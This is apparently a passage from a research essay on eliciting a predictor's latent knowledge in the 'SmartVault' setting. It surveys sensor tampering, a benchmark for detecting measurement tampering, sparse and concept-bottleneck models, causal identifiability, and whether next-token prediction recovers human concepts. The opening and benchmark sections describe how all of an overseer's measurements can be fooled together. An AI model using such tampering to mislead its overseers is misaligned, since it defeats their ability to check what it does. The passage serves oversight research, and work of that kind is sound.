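All of this assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, but a single act of tampering can make them all wrong together. Suppose that in 2 per cent of the cases where the diamond is gone, the thief has hacked the computer that all 22 sensors report through, so that the readings look just as they would if the diamond were there. When the sensors report a diamond, the chance that it is gone is about 1 in 51. Adding a thousand more sensors on the same computer wouldn't lower that chance. The average uncertainty that a group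 leaves about the diamond rises to at least 0.07 bits, and nearly all of it concerns the thefts that the owner most wants to catch.

After the hack, the theorem still applies, but to the concept "the sensors see a diamond". That variable now explains why the groups agree, and it can be inferred from either group alone. More forecasts of this kind would guarantee that the predictor contains the concept a human simulator reports, but not the one a direct translator needs.

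A sensor that the thief can't reach is more useful than any number of sensors within the thief's reach. Suppose each sensor has the usual 10 per cent error rate. If one out-of-reach sensor shows the diamond missing while the others show it in place, the chance of a theft rises from 2 to 15 per cent. If three out-of-reach sensors show it missing, the chance rises to 94 per cent. Training a predictor to forecast these sensors also encourages it to work out from the plan where the diamond will really be. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment with hidden balls, a little extra training on scenes with boxes taught their video model to predict the ball inside, which supports this approach.

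*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a small simulated vault in which every measurement can be tampered with. The vault is a Python list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the program then prints the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one example, the protector overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description, and the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

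Roger and colleagues start with a model that predicts measurements well, including after tampering, and try to use it to detect whether a diamond is really there. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, whose simple actions never fool the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is missing. Training on the true labels makes the task easy, but without those labels for the untrusted programs, the detector may learn whether all three measurements are positive instead of whether the diamond is there. Across this and three other datasets, the best techniques mostly beat simple baselines but fell short of perfect detection.

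The right prediction target to add is less obvious for an evaluative concept, such as whether patients freely agreed to stay in hospital. A hospital could train its predictor to forecast what patients will say about their stay a year later, as well as how many beds will be full. Distinguishing patients who agreed to stay from those the staff pressured could then improve its forecasts. But patients' accounts can be distorted, as sensor readings can, because pressure that lasts long enough can change what patients say.

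### Restricting the architecture

When Liu and colleagues cut the number of past positions a network could see from 100 to two, the network represented the force on a planet almost perfectly, though it predicted orbits less accurately. The restriction worked because physicists already knew that two positions and a law of force are enough to continue an orbit.

An overseer may not know the right restriction for other concepts, and a short context could easily be wrong for them. For example, whether a bracelet is a gift or stolen depends on how its wearer got it, perhaps years ago. A network that is given only the last two frames of video can't determine that, even if it represents the forces on the bracelet cleanly.

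The format of the inputs matters too. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to continue simple oscillations, with each position assigned to one of V numbered bins, and probed how well the networks had learned which bins were close together. With D training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect score was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map of space. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes each position less precise. The raw coordinates that Liu and colleagues used for orbits avoid this tradeoff. When both methods were well tuned, the coordinates also gave better forecasts than the bins at every data size tested, so a more readable design doesn't always reduce accuracy.

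Sparsity is a more general restriction. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a concept can be spread across many neurons. Forcing most weights to be zero makes this harder, because each neuron then has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers this way on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the share they kept to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

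They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another records whether the mark was single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. Removing a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance. The network therefore uses these variables, which people can also recognise.

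Understanding a circuit can also help predict when it will fail. Another model estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to get the depth wrong, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. However, Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

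Later work has extended the result without removing the limit on size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, which they can't do in ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while even a modest language model has billions.

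Sparsity also doesn't determine which concepts a network learns. The quotation-mark neuron exists because predicting Python well requires knowing which quotation mark opened a string. Tracking the diamond would be no more useful to a sparse model predicting permanently looped footage than to an ordinary one. Compactness alone doesn't help either, since Rosas and colleagues found that the world models with the fewest states can be the hardest to interpret. The sparse transformers have few connections but many neurons, so each variable can have its own neuron.

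### Training on labelled concepts

If people know which concept they want, they can train the network to represent it. The simplest way is to add an auxiliary output that predicts the concept and to penalise its mistakes. This makes the concept decodable wherever the labels are right, but the rest of the network may not use the concept.

A *concept bottleneck model*, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, tries to prevent that. It has two stages:

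input → labelled concepts → prediction.

In the SmartVault, the first stage might estimate whether the diamond is in the vault, whether the camera is working, and whether anyone is in the room. The second stage would predict the footage from those three estimates alone, so the network would have to use the concepts.

Three answers are too few to forecast a video. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that bottlenecks often lose accuracy because the list of concepts omits information the task needs. Hybrid designs add a second, unlabeled channel to carry the missing information, but the network can encode anything in that channel.

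Even without a second channel, a labelled unit can carry information beyond its label, which researchers call *information leakage*. Suppose the diamond is in the vault, and the unit for "diamond present" outputs 0.99 when nobody is at the door and 0.98 when a thief is. Anyone reading the unit would take both to mean the diamond is present. If the two situations are equally likely, outputting 0.98 for the thief instead of 0.99 raises the average penalty for wrong concepts by only about 0.007 bits. But the difference gives the second stage up to one bit of information about what will happen next, more than a hundred times as much. Training that weights the penalties for wrong concepts and wrong predictions equally will therefore favour the leak.

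Leakage undermines the overseer's best test of whether a model uses a concept. The overseer could set the diamond unit to zero to see what the model would forecast if the diamond were gone. But this would also erase the unit's information about the thief, so the change in the forecast would have two causes. One remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this "hard" version as an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through.

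*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, by calculating how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than the concept's true value does. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, while two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Low leakage can therefore mean that a model doesn't use its concepts at all. (The comparison comes from a single training run of each design.)

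Some researchers think the worry about leakage is overblown. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it nearly always is, it's unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable. One of its test models had 22 labelled units and 500 unlabelled ones, and the usual measures didn't show that such models were harder to interpret. The paper also argues that partial explanations are still useful, since experts sometimes explain only part of their reasoning.

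That defence of leakage is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a prediction, but less reassuring for an overseer who relies on one unit as an alarm. If the unit also responds to the thief, the lighting or the time of day, it may change for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

#### A language model with 33,000 labelled concepts

The largest recent test comes from a company called Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that generates text by filling in masked words. Just before its output, the network rewrites its internal state as a sum of three parts:

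state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

Each word's score is a weighted sum of the state, so Madsen and colleagues can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to that score. There are more than 33,000 labelled concepts and three times as many unlabelled ones. A smaller model labelled the text passage by passage, because a trillion words was too much for people to label.

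Madsen and colleagues took several steps to limit leakage. Early in training, the output stage received the correct labels instead of the network's own estimates, so the network could not use those units to carry other information. The share of correct labels then fell to half. A separate penalty discouraged overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. The overlap still rose sharply in the final third of the main training run, which they attribute partly to the greater reliance on estimated concepts. A revised penalty in a later stage of training reduced the overlap by 19 per cent.

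Having a labelled direction for a concept didn't guarantee control over it either. After the main run, adding a concept's direction to the network's activations often failed to produce text about that concept. Roughly a third of the concepts, among the less frequent ones, never became active, no matter how strongly the direction was added. Madsen and colleagues then trained the network to respond to such changes, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

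They report that the concepts account for about 88 per cent of the model's word scores. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the scores depend on concepts a person has named. Removing the remainder would raise the figure to 100 per cent, but they kept it because removing it harmed performance too much.

It is hard to determine how much the concept layer reduces overall accuracy. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 to 67.3 per cent for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the loss in accuracy doesn't grow with scale. This result is encouraging but tentative, because the concept layer makes up about 89 per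 cent of the parameters in the smallest models, which handicaps them and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

#### What the labels can't supply

In a pilot study, people rated how well a concept's name fitted the words most associated with it. Machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. So the names are sensible, but the study only tested how well they match vocabulary. A "theft" label marks passages that are recognisably about theft, but an overseer needs to know whether a theft has happened, even when nobody in the passage suspects one.

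A bottleneck can make this problem worse. If people label a flawless fake as a diamond, training pushes the "diamond present" unit to follow appearances, and every forecast has to pass through that unit. The part of the predictor that looks most trustworthy would then be a human simulator. Training only on labels that somebody has checked in person avoids teaching this error, but it doesn't determine what the unit will do in cases nobody can check.

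### Interventions and varied environments

Labels specify which variable a network should represent. Researchers in causal representation learning study when data can do this without labels. They call a hidden variable *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless differences such as its units or its position in a list.

Observation alone is often not enough. Suppose the air in the vault has a temperature t and a humidity h that vary independently, each following a standard bell curve, and that every sensor reports some mixture of the two. Now define

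u = (t + h)/√2 and v = (t − h)/√2.

If temperature and humidity vary independently and each follows a standard bell curve, they can be mixed into two new variables, u and v, that also vary independently and follow standard bell curves. A model that uses u and v fits the data exactly as well as one that uses temperature and humidity, no matter how many readings are collected. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) cites a 2020 proof that separating such factors is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

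A change in the environment can show which pair is the original. If a faulty heater quadruples the variance of t and leaves h unchanged, t and h remain independent, but u and v now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the original pair is independent both before and after the fault. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) describes a general method based on this idea, using an extra observed variable such as the environment each reading came from.

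The main results differ in how much change they require.

- If the observations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, and the hidden variables also affect one another linearly, one *perfect* intervention on each variable is enough. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. In the worst case, leaving out even one variable makes the answer ambiguous (*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises the proof).
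- A more general result that *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reviews needs at least two perfect interventions on each variable, with effects that differ almost everywhere.
- Deliberate interventions aren't always necessary. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that varied environments can be enough if the relations among the hidden variables change sufficiently while the way they produce the observations stays the same.

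Tampering violates that last condition, because hacking a camera changes how the room produces the footage. Treating the hack as one more hidden variable would still violate an assumption of many of these proofs, that different hidden states produce different observations, because a looped recording gives the same footage whether or not the diamond is there. As with the sensors, the owner needs at least one observation that the hack doesn't affect.

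The number of interventions required is another obstacle. If Steerling's labelled concepts were hidden variables of this kind, identifying them would take at least 33,000 separate interventions under the first result and 66,000 under the second. Some interventions are easy, such as moving a diamond. It is far harder to change whether a patient consents without changing anything else about the treatment, and it would often be wrong to try. Developers could vary consent freely in a simulation, but the predictor would then learn whatever the simulation's programmers took consent to be.

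Identifying the variables doesn't guarantee a correct account of what happens when someone changes them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which an identified model still misdescribes the effects of interventions. An overseer needs an accurate description of those effects to compare plans.

### Does next-token prediction already recover human concepts?

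One theorem suggests that language models may need none of this. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (not the group that studied orbits), argue that next-token prediction recovers human-interpretable concepts up to a linear map. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c generates both the context x and the next token. Under further conditions, the network's internal state f(x) is approximately

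f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The list in square brackets has one entry for every possible *combination* of concept values. With two yes-or-no concepts, say "a theft has happened" and "the owner knows", it has four entries.

This would help explain why linear probes work as often as they do. But "up to a linear map" doesn't guarantee that the map can be reversed. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 possible combinations. If the network's state has 4,096 numbers, A maps a longer list to a shorter one, so different beliefs about the concepts can produce the same state.

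The theorem also doesn't single out the concepts that people use. The same four combinations can be described with "a theft has happened" and "the owner is right about whether there was a theft". This changes only the names of the entries in the list of probabilities, so the theorem applies equally well to both descriptions. The claim that "human-interpretable" concepts generated the text is an assumption.

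A third difficulty is that the approximation requires the text to reveal the concepts almost completely. Liu, Gong and colleagues allow for some ambiguity and acknowledge that a speaker's intentions may never show in the words. But their error term shrinks only as the ambiguity disappears, and overseers most need help with facts that the text leaves unclear.

They also assume that there are enough tokens, one more than the number of dimensions in the network's state, that barely differ in what they suggest about the concepts. This is plausible for "the" and "a", but less so for thousands of tokens at once. The assumption also weakens the conclusion, because the matrix A is built from those same small differences. Smaller differences shrink the error, but they also shrink the part of the state that carries the concepts, so the error may still be large relative to that part.

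The experiments are consistent with the theorem but are a weak test of it. Liu, Gong and colleagues took 27 sets of word pairs, each set covering one yes-or-no concept on which the paired words differ. In several families of language models, they compared the difference between the activations for the two words in a pair with the direction found by a linear classifier trained on the same activations. As the theorem predicts, the two directions matched for the same concept and mostly didn't for different ones. But some agreement was likely anyway, because both directions came from the same words.

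They also tested whether sparse autoencoders, which look for concepts without labels, had found these 27. In all four types of autoencoder, even the best-matching features had average correlations below 0.8 with the classifiers' estimates. So a concept that a labelled probe can read may still be hard to find for someone who doesn't know to look for it. Liu, Gong and colleagues used word pairs because sentences that differ in only one concept are hard to write, even for people. To test consent in the same way, an overseer would need pairs of hospital records that differ only in whether the patient agreed.
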